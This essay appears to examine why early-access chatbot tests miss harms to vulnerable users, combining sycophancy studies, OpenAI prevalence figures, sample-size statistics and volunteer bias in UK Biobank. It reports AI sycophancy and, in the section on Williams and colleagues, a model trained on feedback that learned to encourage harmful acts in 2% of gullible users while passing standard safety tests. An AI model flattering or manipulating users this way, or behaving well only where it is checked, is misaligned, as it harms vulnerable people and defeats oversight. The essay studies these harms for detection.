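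These recruits signed up for $100, and many had little interest in the product. An opt-in phase for ChatGPT users who ask to try the next version would probably attract more people who are strongly attached to the chatbot. That could make emotional reliance easier to find, as long as somebody examines how these people use the chatbot and doesn't just ask whether they like it.

### Discussing a quarrel with a flattering chatbot

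Sycophancy is easier to study than emotional reliance in one respect, because it can change a person's judgement within minutes. To measure how common it was, Cheng and colleagues first gave 11 models 3,027 requests for personal advice and looked at the replies that clearly approved or disapproved of what the user had done or planned to do. The models approved in about 87% of these replies, compared with 39% for human advisers. These figures exclude replies that did not clearly take a side, which made up between 57% and 86% of each model's replies in the October 2025 preprint.

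The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong. The models took the writer's side in 51% of cases.

They then tested how such approval affects people. The experiment closest to early-access testing had 800 participants from Prolific, another platform for paid studies. Each recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. Half talked to a sycophantic version instructed to treat their conduct as reasonable, and the rest to a version instructed to treat it as unreasonable. Both versions were polite.

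Afterwards, participants rated themselves on seven-point scales. Those who had talked to the sycophantic version felt about one point (25%) more in the right and about half a point (10%) less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, they could attribute these differences to the chatbot with much more confidence than the MIT team could attribute loneliness to heavy use.

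The effects were larger in two other experiments, where 1,605 people imagined themselves in somebody else's quarrel and read a single prepared reply. Flattery raised their conviction that they were right by 62% in one experiment and 43% in the other. In messages to the other person in the quarrel, about 75% of these participants apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after a flattering one. A warm, informal style had no clear influence on how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the quarrel. It also did not matter whether the researchers said the reply came from a human or an AI.

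The conversations suggest how this works. In Cheng and colleagues' preprint, the sycophantic version mentioned the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its replies, and the critical version did so much more often. A company with early-access volunteers could look for the same omission in their conversations without asking them anything.

The size of these effects is uncertain for two reasons. The researchers compared flattery with disapproval and had no neutral version, partly because participants tended to interpret neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from the disapproving version making people doubt themselves. The experiments also measured what people intended to do about a quarrel and did not check whether they later apologised.

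### Approval of the model that does harm

Participants preferred the sycophantic version, even though it had made them less willing to repair their relationships. In the live experiment, they rated its answers 9% higher and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Written comments would not have revealed the problem either, because people called the sycophantic version "objective", "fair" or "honest" about as often as they did the critical version.

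A company might hope to solve this by telling its testers what to look for. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested a similar approach with 2,610 people on Prolific. All of them talked to a sycophantic chatbot about a quarrel, and some saw a banner above the chat throughout. The most explicit banner warned that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and that this could harm their relationships and well-being.

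The explicit warnings made people trust the chatbot slightly less and consider it less objective, but had no clear effect on how convinced they were that they were right or how willing they were to make amends. The results don't rule out a small reduction in how right people felt, of up to about a fifth of a standard deviation. Still, they suggest that a well-briefed volunteer could give a flattering model a lower rating while being influenced by it almost as much as anyone else. That lower rating would still be useful to the company.

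Ratings may also fail to reflect how sycophantic a model is. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people discussed topics such as the four-day week with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version had instructions to put accuracy before agreement, one had no special instructions, and two had instructions to be sycophantic, one mildly and the other strongly. In a separate test, a user kept pressing each version to give wrong answers to factual questions. The version instructed to favor accuracy ended up with the right answer 82% of the time, the one with no special instructions 60%, and the strongly sycophantic one 9%.

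Participants gave the accurate version the lowest ratings, with an average satisfaction of 3.76 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary version. They did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one, which is mildly reassuring about companies' incentives to make chatbots more flattering. It is less reassuring about testing, because a volunteer panel of this kind could have approved of the ordinary version and the strongly sycophantic one about equally, even though they behaved very differently under pressure.

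The study had only about 50 people for each version, so it could have missed modest differences in approval. It also can't show whether participants disliked being contradicted or disliked only the way the accurate version did so. If they disliked only the way it did so, a company might be able to make an accurate model that people enjoy using.

These experiments show that people on average like a model that flatters them, but not that the people it harms most are the ones who like it most. The evidence for that is weaker. In the MIT trial, participants who trusted the chatbot more at the end of the month were also more emotionally dependent on it, as were those who saw it as a friend. Sharma and colleagues also found that potentially disempowering conversations with Claude received unusually high ratings.

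Some people in distress look for affirmation. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* draws on about 3,600 posts and 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT in the second half of 2025. The users who valued the chatbot's affirming style included people dealing with trauma, people with low self-esteem and people with little support from friends or family. They said it had helped them recognise abuse, get through a crisis or stop criticising themselves, and some credited it with saving their lives.

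The protests after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o provide more extreme examples. They led OpenAI to restore GPT-4o temporarily for paying users. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that people who campaigned to keep the model described it as a companion and a substitute for a therapist. One user in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) felt that their companion, Rui, could not exist on any other model, and another wrote, "He's my everything."

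Some of these people may have been right that GPT-4o was good for them. Attachment doesn't prove harm, and an outsider can't easily tell whether a lonely person is using a chatbot to get through a bad year or to avoid everyone they know. Satisfaction ratings don't help distinguish the two, because they would be high in both cases.

### Users who notice

There is also good evidence that users can recognise sycophancy and resent it. ChatGPT's most vocal users objected to the April 2025 update almost at once, and many people in the Reddit study developed their own tests for flattery. They proposed bad business ideas to see whether ChatGPT would praise them, asked the same question in different tones, or gave the same work to Claude or Gemini and compared the answers. By a rough keyword count, about 8% of the discussion concerned instructions that might make ChatGPT less agreeable.

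Some of the people who complained were vulnerable themselves. One user with health anxiety wrote that the chatbot gave them illness statistics whenever they asked, which made the anxiety worse, and then offered more. Another had stopped talking to chatbots about personal matters after realising that loneliness had led them to accept the flattery. Volunteers like these would be very useful to a company because they can describe from experience what the harm is like and how it begins.

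Vulnerable users do sometimes notice harm, then, but they seem more likely to notice some harms than others. The user with health anxiety already knew that looking up illnesses was bad for them. Someone who comes to believe that they have made a great discovery has no such warning, and may recognise the flattery only when the belief collapses. One Reddit user was sure that a project would succeed because ChatGPT kept praising it. After learning that ChatGPT tends to praise users' ideas, they lost all motivation and gave up. A two-week test that ended before then would have missed this harm and recorded an enthusiastic user.

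The Reddit study also can't show what share of affected people notice, since it includes only people who chose to post about it. The researchers found positive reactions in about 10% of the discussion and serious concerns in slightly less by matching words automatically, and they regarded the figures as rough estimates.

### An effect confined to a few people

Cheng and colleagues' experiments support their limited conclusion that almost anyone can be susceptible to sycophancy. The average effect was too large to have plausibly come from a few unusual participants. A company could learn the same thing from an early-access group of ordinary volunteers if it randomly assigned them to different versions and measured their judgement as well as their satisfaction.

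But an effect on almost everyone can still be much greater for some. The researchers looked for such differences using the traits they had recorded. In one of the experiments with prepared replies, the effect on how right people felt was stronger among those with positive attitudes to AI. The personality questionnaire covered five broad traits with only ten items. One trait was neuroticism, a tendency to anxiety and low mood, but a couple of questions about temperament can't identify someone who is isolated, bereaved or prone to delusion.

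In any case, the live experiment would have had too few highly susceptible participants for their reactions to show in the average. Suppose one participant in 100 was so susceptible that flattery raised their conviction by 2.5 points instead of one. That would be eight people in the experiment, with about four talking to each version. They would raise the average effect by only 0.015 points, while the margin of error on that average was more than 0.2 points.

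Even if the researchers had known exactly who these eight people were, they would have been comparing four people with four others. The published margin of error implies that individual answers typically varied by about 1.6 points around the average, so this comparison would have a margin of error of more than two points in either direction, which is too wide to distinguish an effect of 2.5 points from an effect of one. If one participant in ten were this susceptible, there would be about 40 on each side and a margin of about 0.7 points, and the difference would be clear. An experiment of this size can therefore find a much larger effect in a sizeable group, provided the researchers have asked the question that identifies the group, but not in a group as rare as one in 100.

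The scale also limits how large an effect could appear. People who talked to the critical version rated themselves a little over 4 out of 7, so flattery could raise the average by just under three points at most. Someone who became convinced that they were a prophet could get the same top score as someone who was certain they had been right not to invite their sister to a party.

To avoid causing distress, the researchers chose minor, ambiguous disputes, such as leaving a sibling off a guest list or going to an ex-partner's art show without telling a new partner. They screened out 881 of the 1,713 people recruited for the live experiment because those people could not recall a very similar dispute. They also instructed the chatbot to offer to skip any sensitive topic. These are reasonable ways to protect participants, but they exclude the conversations in which sycophancy is most dangerous.

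A larger sample would solve only part of this. If a group makes up 1% of the population, an experiment with 80,000 participants would include 800 of its members, as many people as took part in Cheng and colleagues' live experiment. Researchers could then measure the effect on the group well. That assumes its members volunteer at the same rate as everyone else and keep answering questions until the end. It also assumes that researchers would be willing to let a chatbot flatter them about something that mattered to them.

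## Detecting a harm that falls on a small minority of users

A chatbot can harm a small group of users even when it gives everyone the same advice, because that advice is riskier for some people than for others. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) collected answers to health and money questions from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and used another AI model to rate their safety. The answers scored about 5 out of 7, or "safe", when the rating model was given no information about the user. The same answers scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe", when it was also given a profile of a highly vulnerable user. The profiles were hypothetical and the researchers did not formally check the model's ratings against those of human raters, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Still, a tester with savings and a good doctor could follow such advice without being harmed,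 and so have nothing to report.

A model can also learn to behave worse towards a few users than towards everyone else. This is harder to detect, because the other testers never see the bad behaviour.

### A model that misbehaved with 2% of users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. In a setting called therapy-talk, the model was given a short profile of a user and replied to that user's message about a problem such as gambling, drinking or anger. Another copy of Llama, playing the user, rated the reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and trained the model on both. They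 repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

At first, every simulated user was "gameable", meaning that a harmful reply could win their approval. Within a few rounds of training, the model went from giving mostly sensible advice to encouraging whatever the user was tempted to do. For example, it told a pharmacist with a gambling addiction that her plan to sell medication from the pharmacy was "clever" and explained how to hide it.

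The researchers then made most of the users non-gameable, so that their ratings no longer rewarded such replies. These users' profiles suggested that they were independent, while those of gameable users suggested that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Encouraging everyone would have displeased the other 98%, and encouraging nobody would have missed the highest ratings from the 2%, so the model had to tell the two groups apart to score as well as possible with both.

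Standard tests did not reveal the change. They checked whether the model changed its answer to a quiz question when the user suggested a different one, whether it praised a poem or an argument more if the user said they liked it, and whether it completed unfinished sentences with abusive text. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as it had before training. Nothing in the test prompts suggested a gameable user, so they did not trigger the harmful behavior. An early-access group with no gameable members would also have seen no change. When the researchers mixed ordinary safety data into the training, models did better on the tests but were still harmful in therapy-talk.

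The experiment shows that this kind of targeting can emerge, but not how often it does in real products, because the users were simulated and the models were small. Harmful behaviour also emerged in the Gemma 2 models the researchers tried, but the largest had only 27 billion parameters.

The profiles also made gameable users easy to recognise. In a follow-up, the profiles differed only in favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the others, and the model learned to exploit this difference even faster. In another version, both kinds of user started with identical profiles and messages, so the model could tell them apart only from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others. But half of the users in these follow-ups were gameable, so the results don't show that a model could pick out 2% of users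 from subtle hints.

### Evidence from real users and newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2% experiment with real people, which Williams and colleagues thought would be very costly and might be unethical. Meta has, however, trained a model on real users' approval. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Llama to write replies more likely to receive a heart, which users of Meta's chatbot can attach to a message. In a live A/B test, the most heavily trained version received 28% more hearts than the ordinary one. It was also more cheerful, sometimes said goodbye for no reason, and scored lower on the company's measures of helpfulness and safety.

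The largest increases in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. This suggests that training on approval can increase approval most in the conversations where emotionally reliant users are likely to be. The researchers did not look for harm to vulnerable users, so the result is not evidence that the model targeted them.

Newer models also adapt to what they know about a user. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) sent 14 models messages written as if from a particular invented person and designed to elicit unwarranted agreement. Adding a one-paragraph profile of that person before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of seven percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, and a profile of somebody else made little difference.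 The models were not singling out gullible people, but the result fits OpenAI's finding that stored memories can make the effects of sycophancy worse. A tester with a new account, and so no stored memories, would miss this effect.

The same study gives some reason to doubt that human approval generally pushes models towards flattery. In three collections of human judgements, people chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. However, the therapy-talk result does not depend on most people rewarding flattery, because a small minority could strongly prefer it even if the average preference is weak.

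### How many users show signs of a problem

The 2% in the experiment was an arbitrary choice. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for real users, published that October:

| Sign | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
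| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Some people show more than one of these signs, so adding the rows would count them more than once. In the suicide row, the figure for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

OpenAI warned that small changes in its methods could greatly alter these estimates. Rare conditions are hard to count because even a good detector produces many false alarms. Suppose that 50 people in 100,000 are showing signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector finds 40 of them but also wrongly flags three in every 10,000 of the others, or about 30 people. It has flagged 70 people, or 0.07%, but nearly half of those flags are mistakes, and it has missed ten people who needed help.

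Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking, which is about 70 to 210 times OpenAI's 0.07%. But their range describes a lasting tendency, which may never lead to illness, while OpenAI's figure describes signs that appeared in users' chats during one week. The share of users who show such signs at some point in a year would be 0.07% if the same people showed them every week, but about 3.6% if each week's cases were unrelated to the last.

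### Rates per user, per conversation and per message

Sharma and colleagues counted conversations, not users. According to Anthropic's summary, Claude showed severe potential to distort a user's beliefs in about one conversation in 1,300, their value judgements in one in 2,100 and their actions in one in 6,000. For beliefs, "severe" meant that Claude had confirmed a delusion or made up information.

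One in 1,300, or 0.077%, is close to OpenAI's 0.07% only by coincidence, because the two figures measure different things. OpenAI counted people who showed signs of illness, however ChatGPT replied. Sharma and colleagues counted conversations in which Claude's replies could mislead someone, whether or not that person was ill. A user with psychosis who receives an excellent answer would count only toward OpenAI's figure.

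Converting a rate per conversation into a rate per user also requires knowing how the conversations are distributed among users. Suppose 1,000 people each have ten conversations in a week, with ten messages in each, and one person sends five alarming messages in a single conversation. That is 0.1% of users, 0.01% of conversations and 0.005% of messages. If the same person did this in all ten conversations, the rate per user would stay at 0.1%, but the other two would be ten times higher. A company needs the rate per user to decide how many testers to recruit. The rate per conversation or message is more useful for working out how many chats somebody will have to review.

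The share of worrying conversations also depends on what people use the model for. Sharma and colleagues found at least moderate potential for distortion in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of conversations about software development. A preview confined to a coding tool, like OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6, would therefore produce very few worrying conversations even if it included many vulnerable people.

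### The chance that a test includes nobody at risk

Suppose a company recruits 5,000 people who are typical of ChatGPT's users and watches them for a week. On average, 3.5 of them (5,000 × 0.0007) will show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The chance that none will is (1 − 0.0007)^5,000, or about 3%.

An opt-in group may do much worse, since people with mental illness tend to volunteer less for health research. If people showing these signs joined at a quarter of their usual rate, the average number in the group would fall to just under one, and the chance of having none would rise to 42%. The model would also not harm everyone at risk, and the table shows what happens if it harms one in ten of them.

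| Testers in a group of 5,000 | Average number | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| Showing signs, joining at the usual rate | 3.5 | 3% |
| Showing signs, joining at a quarter of the usual rate | 0.875 | 42% |
| Harmed, if people at risk join at the usual rate | 0.35 | 70% |
| Harmed, if they join at a quarter of the usual rate | 0.0875 | 92% |

The quarter and the one in ten are invented figures. For other harms, volunteering could make detection easier. If the 0.15% of users with heightened attachment were keen to try the next version and joined at four times their usual rate, there would be about 30 of them among 5,000 testers. If the model harmed one in ten of them, the chance of seeing no cases among them would be only 5%. The same opt-in group could therefore be good for finding emotional reliance but nearly useless for finding psychosis.

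A longer test could also include more people at risk. Over four weeks, 5,000 typical testers would include between 3.5 and 14 people who showed signs of psychosis or mania, depending on how many of them showed signs in more than one week.

### What a test with no cases can rule out

If none of the testers comes to harm, the company can still calculate how common the harm might be. Suppose the true rate is *p* and the group has *n* members. The chance of seeing no cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. By convention, statisticians rule out a rate if it would produce a result like this less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they cannot rule out is therefore the one for which

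(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *np* is about 3 and *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

With 5,000 testers and no cases, the rate could still be as high as 3/5,000, or 0.06%. That would be 480,000 of the 800 million people who were using ChatGPT each week in late 2025.

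This limit is too low for most early-access tests, because it assumes that testers are typical users and that the company notices every harm. If the company notices only half of the harms, the limit rises from 0.06% to 0.12%. If it notices every harm, but the harm falls only on people who join at a quarter of their usual rate, the limit is 0.24%. If those people cannot join at all, the test sets no limit on how many of them the model would harm, however many other testers there are.

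The calculation is more revealing when the company applies it only to the vulnerable testers. If 5% of the population is prone to delusional thinking, a group of 5,000 might include 250 such people. If the company knew who they were and none of them came to harm, it could rule out a rate above about 1.2% among people like them. But the group would include only three or four people showing signs of psychosis or mania. The rule of three is inaccurate for such small numbers, so the company would have to solve the original equation, which gives an upper limit of 53% for four people. A model that harmed half of all such users would still have about a 6% chance of harming none of these four.

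### Comparing the new model with the old one

Showing that a new version is worse than the old one takes far more people. Suppose that 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a week with the old version, and that the new version doubles this to 0.14%. The company randomly assigns half its testers to each version. It wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

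Chance alone makes the difference between two groups vary from one test to the next, and the standard error measures by how much. To meet both requirements, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors. This is the sum of 1.96, which comes from the 5% threshold, and 0.84, which comes from the 80% power. With *p*₁ and *p*₂ as the two rates, the number of people needed in each group is

*n* = 2.8² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

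With rates of 0.0007 and 0.0014, the formula gives about 33,600 people in each group, or 67,200 in all. As a check, in groups of that size we would expect about 23.5 cases with the old version and 47 with the new one. The standard error of the difference between these counts is roughly the square root of their sum, √70.5, or 8.4, so the difference of 23.5 is 2.8 standard errors.

If the company split 5,000 testers between the versions instead, it would expect 1.75 cases in one group and 3.5 in the other, a gap that often arises by chance. Detecting a smaller effect, such as a rise of a fifth from 0.07% to 0.084%, would take about 616,000 people in each group.

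Companies can run A/B tests on this scale with their ordinary users. Han and colleagues compared hearts on at least a million prompts for each version, with a baseline rate of 0.1%. That was enough to detect the 28% increase easily, but a 9.7% increase from a more lightly trained version only just reached statistical significance. Their calculation also treated every prompt as independent, but one person can send many prompts and may be fond of hearts, so the real uncertainty was probably greater. Hearts are also easy to count, whereas a company looking for psychosis would have to examine the conversations.

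A company with fewer testers could look for milder signs that occur more often. Sharma and colleagues found mild potential to distort beliefs in about one conversation in 60, for instance when Claude was sycophantic or let a minor factual error pass. Detecting a doubling of that rate would take only about 1,400 conversations with each version, ideally each from a different person. This would be a sensible way to catch a model that had become more flattering towards everyone, but it would miss the model trained in therapy-talk, which behaved normally with 98% of users and so would have shown ordinary testers few mild signs.

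### What one case can prove

Showing that the harm exists doesn't require any of these sample sizes, because one well-documented case can be enough. But in a typical group of 5,000 people, three or four will show signs of psychosis or mania during the week whichever version they use, so a tester falling ill is not in itself evidence against the model.

Evidence that a reply harmed a user has to come from how the case developed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe how ChatGPT told a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet, and advised him to warn national security agencies. A transcript of such a conversation proves that the model can give a false and dangerous reply. To show that the reply did harm, an investigator would also want to know whether the user already held the belief, whether he acted on it and what else was happening in his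 life. Users sometimes supply part of this themselves. Sharma and colleagues found people who sent messages that Claude had written or coached them on, then came back to say they had regretted it immediately.

How much the company learns from finding no cases depends on how likely that result would be if the model were harmful. Suppose the company initially sees a 50% chance that the model harms one in ten users with signs of psychosis or mania. If these users join the test at a quarter of their usual rate, a harmful model would produce no cases 92% of the time, and a harmless one would do so 100% of the time. After a test with no cases, the company should lower its estimate to 0.92/(0.92 + 1), or 48%. One well-documented case would raise the estimate to near certainty, because a harmless model would almost never produce one.

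A lack of complaints can be even less informative than a lack of cases. Thumbs-up ratings were below average when users of Claude appeared to have acted on its advice against their own values, but above average when users had adopted false beliefs and apparently acted on them.

Researchers can also use a small number of cases to test later models. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined about 391,000 messages from 19 people, mostly exchanged with GPT-4o. Nine of them had discussed new pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) turned similar logs from 18 people who reported psychological harm into a test. They gave newer models the conversations up to a certain point and had them write the next reply. An AI judge found delusional content, such as endorsement of a user's delusion,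 in 15.6% of GPT-5.4's replies and 70% of those from one version of Grok 4.20, compared with 86.2% of the original replies.

These percentages do not show how common the behaviour is in everyday use, because the researchers chose passages where the original chatbot had behaved badly. That choice also exaggerates the improvement, since GPT-4o's rate was only 50.3% when they ran it again on the same passages. But the logs came from 18 people who had reported harm, and a company would struggle to find as many through an early-access test. If a model harmed one in ten of the 0.07% of users who show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, the company would need about 257,000 typical testers to expect 18 cases.

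## Who volunteered for UK Biobank, and what reweighting corrected

The calculations for a test group of 5,000 used an invented figure, that people showing signs of psychosis or mania would join at a quarter of the usual rate. A real figure would have to come from a study that has information about the people who did not join. UK Biobank, a health study, recruited half a million people in Britain between 2006 and 2010, and its organisers kept basic records on most of those who never replied.

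UK Biobank invited 9,238,453 people aged 40–69 who lived within about 25 miles of an assessment centre, and 503,317 of them (5.45%) took part. In *Comparison of Sociodemographic and Health-Related Characteristics of UK Biobank Participants*, Fry, Littlejohns and colleagues (2017) compared these volunteers with the other people invited and with national surveys. In the least deprived areas 8.3% of those invited joined, compared with 3.1% in the most deprived. Among men aged 45–54, 15% of the volunteers smoked, compared with 22% of the general population, and 4.6% reported cardiovascular disease, compared with 10.9%. At ages 70–74, death rates were 46% lower for male volunteers and 56% lower for female volunteers than for men and women nationally.

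But the volunteers were not better off in every way. Prostate cancer was more common among them, perhaps because health-conscious men are more likely to get tested. Volunteers aged 45–54 who smoked were more likely than other smokers their age to smoke 20 or more cigarettes a day. Batty, Gale and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of risk factor associations in UK Biobank*, also found a higher suicide rate among the volunteers than in more representative surveys. A company whose testers are healthier than average therefore can't assume that every kind of problem is rarer among them.

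### Weighting the volunteers to match the census

Researchers can correct for such differences by reweighting, as the canteen manager did. In the most deprived areas, 3.1% of people invited joined, so each volunteer stands for about 32 people invited and gets a weight of 32. A volunteer from the least deprived areas gets a weight of 12.

In *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering* (2024), Van Alten, Domingue and colleagues weighted the volunteers using ten traits at once, including age, education, employment, housing and self-reported health. They took a 5% sample of the 2011 census, which had a response rate of 95%, and kept the 687,491 people who could have received an invitation. They then combined these people with the volunteers and used a statistical model to estimate how likely someone with each combination of traits was to join. They gave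 more weight to volunteers who had been less likely to join.

The table shows how well this worked for some of the traits.

| Trait | Census | Volunteers | Volunteers after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| In poor health | 9.3% | 4.4% | 8.5% |
| Unemployed | 3.3% | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| Owns home | 73.6% | 89.9% | 75.3% |
| Has a degree or equivalent | 27.8% | 33.6% | 29.0% |
| Lives alone | 18.1% | 18.5% | 18.6% |

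Volunteering also distorted the relationships between traits. In the census, people in poor health were about 50 percentage points less likely than others to have paid work, but among the volunteers the gap was only 30 points. Van Alten and colleagues tested 21 such associations and found bias in all of them, including two that had the wrong sign. In the census, people born before 1950 were about five points more likely than younger people to report poor health, but among the volunteers they were about half a point less likely. The volunteer data also showed women as less likely than men to belong to the older group, when the census showed the opposite.

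Weighting removed an average of 87% of the bias from associations between yes-or-no traits. This figure slightly overstates how well weighting works, because the researchers were checking the same traits they had used to build the weights. When they rebuilt the weights without the two traits in each association, the correction fell to 69%. That is a better guide to what a company could achieve for a trait it has not measured in its users, although it still depends on that trait being related to the ones the company has measured. A company has something like a census of how often and at what time of day its users open its chatbot, but it has no such record of which users are lonely.

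Weighting also makes a sample less informative, because the results come to depend more on a few people. Statisticians describe the loss with an effective sample size, the number of randomly chosen people who would give an equally precise answer. If the weights average one, it is

*n* / (1 + variance of the weights).

In the canteen example, the two weights of 5 and 48 weights of five-sixths have a variance of 0.67, so the 50 volunteers provide only as much information as 30 randomly chosen staff. UK Biobank's 491,268 usable volunteers were equivalent to about 157,000 people, or 32%, on average across the associations for which van Alten and colleagues calculated this figure. UK Biobank is large enough to remain useful after that loss, but the same proportion would reduce 5,000 early-access testers to the equivalent of 1,600.

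In *Participation bias in the UK Biobank distorts genetic associations and downstream analyses*, Schoeler, Speed and colleagues (2023) used the Health Survey for England to build a different set of weights. The survey covered fewer people than the census but recorded smoking, drinking, weight and income. The weights ranged from 0.02 to 50, so some volunteers counted 2,500 times as much as others. Weighting raised the rates of schizophrenia and alcohol addiction in the sample, although the researchers had used neither diagnosis to build the weights.

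The genetic results changed less. Schoeler and colleagues estimated how far the same genetic variants influenced both traits in each of 153 pairs. Weighting changed the sign for 17 pairs, but none of these reversals was statistically significant, and only five of the 153 pairs changed by more than chance could readily explain. Estimates for traits such as education, diet and smoking changed more than those for blood pressure or cholesterol. This is a bad sign for chatbot tests, which study behaviour.

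Reweighting doesn't always lead to the same answer. Schoeler and colleagues found that heritability (the share of variation that genes account for) clearly changed for five traits, and it fell for four of them. *Correcting for volunteer bias in GWAS increases SNP effect sizes* (2025), another study of UK Biobank, reports that correction raised heritability. The two studies may have looked at different traits, but a company should still try more than one set of weights before relying on the result.

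### How joining can create or hide an association

A study that few smokers join would underestimate how common smoking is. Who joins can also distort the relationship between two traits. *Collider scope* (Munafò, Tilling and colleagues, 2017) explains this second effect with two coins and a bell that rings whenever at least one coin lands heads. The coins don't influence each other, but among the tosses when the bell rang, a tail on one coin always comes with a head on the other. Similarly, if either of two traits can lead someone to join a study, a volunteer who lacks one is more likely to have the other.

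Suppose a chatbot has 8,000 users, 3,000 of them heavy users. Anyone who is lonely or a heavy user has a 10% chance of volunteering for early access, and everyone else has a 5% chance. The table shows what the company would find if heavy users really were lonelier, and if they were not.

| What is true of all users | Group | Lonely, among all users | Lonely, among volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users are lonelier | Heavy users | 1,000 of 3,000 (33%) | 100 of 300 (33%) |
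| | Other users | 1,000 of 5,000 (20%) | 100 of 300 (33%) |
| Heavy users are no lonelier | Heavy users | 600 of 3,000 (20%) | 60 of 300 (20%) |
| | Other users | 1,000 of 5,000 (20%) | 100 of 300 (33%) |

Relying on volunteers hides a real association in the first case and creates a false one in the second, where heavy use seems to go with being less lonely. The company could correct both results by counting each volunteer who is neither lonely nor a heavy user 20 times and each of the others 10 times. But to know that these weights are right, it would have to find out how many of the people who did not volunteer were lonely.

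Both errors have occurred in the Avon Longitudinal Study of Parents and Children (ALSPAC), which has followed families in the west of England since the early 1990s. Munafò and colleagues found no association in the full study between a mother's genetic risk of smoking and whether she had a degree. In a smaller group of about 1,000 mothers, chosen because they had given DNA samples several times, those at higher genetic risk of smoking were more likely to have degrees. Smokers were less likely to be in this group and graduates more likely, so selection is a natural explanation. Taylor, Jones and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring the association of genetic factors with participation*, found the opposite error. Mothers with genes associated with more education were less likely to have smoked, but the association almost disappeared among those still attending clinics 17 or 18 years after the birth.

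Selection of this kind may also explain a 2020 report that smokers were less likely to catch COVID-19. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* showed that selection could make smoking look strongly protective even if it had no effect on infection.

These distortions can be small. In computer simulations loosely based on UK Biobank, Munafò and colleagues gave people a genetic score that had no connection with a health outcome, then let both the outcome and a trait linked to the score affect who joined. When both effects on joining were weak, the simulated study nearly always correctly found no connection. When they were stronger, it often found a connection that did not exist. Even then the false connection was tiny, and it looked convincing mainly because the study had half a million participants. In an early-access test with a few thousand people,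 chance would usually be a bigger problem than a bias of that size.

Randomly assigning testers to the old or new version after they join avoids much of the problem, because the version can't have influenced who volunteered. But the problem can return if the version influences who drops out.

### The case for unrepresentative volunteers

In *Why representativeness should be avoided*, the epidemiologists Rothman, Gallacher and Hatch (2013) argue that researchers worry too much about whether their participants are typical. A study of whether smoking causes heart disease needs smokers and non-smokers who are otherwise comparable, but they do not have to resemble the national population.

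Batty and colleagues tested this by comparing UK Biobank with 18 English and Scottish health surveys that had an average response rate of 68%. People who had ever smoked died of cardiovascular disease at 2.04 times the rate of those who never had in UK Biobank, and at 1.99 times the rate in the surveys. All 17 risk factors they examined for cardiovascular death had associations in the same direction in both sources, though some differed in strength. Smoking also had a weaker association with lung cancer in UK Biobank than in the surveys.

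Research on mental illness also provides some support. *Psychosocial correlates with depressive symptoms* describes a Stockholm study in which 53% of the 19,744 randomly selected people invited took part. People with a psychiatric diagnosis were less likely to take part. Yet in official registers, income, education and country of origin had similar associations with psychiatric diagnosis among participants and non-participants.

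Van Alten and colleagues objected that almost a third of the people invited to the surveys Batty used did not take part, so the surveys and UK Biobank might share the same bias. But their own weights made little difference to most of the associations between lifestyle and death, which supports Batty's conclusion for those associations. Exercise was an exception, because completely inactive people died at 1.34 times the rate of the most active before weighting and 2.03 times afterwards. Perhaps the inactive people who were well enough to visit an assessment centre were healthier than most inactive people.

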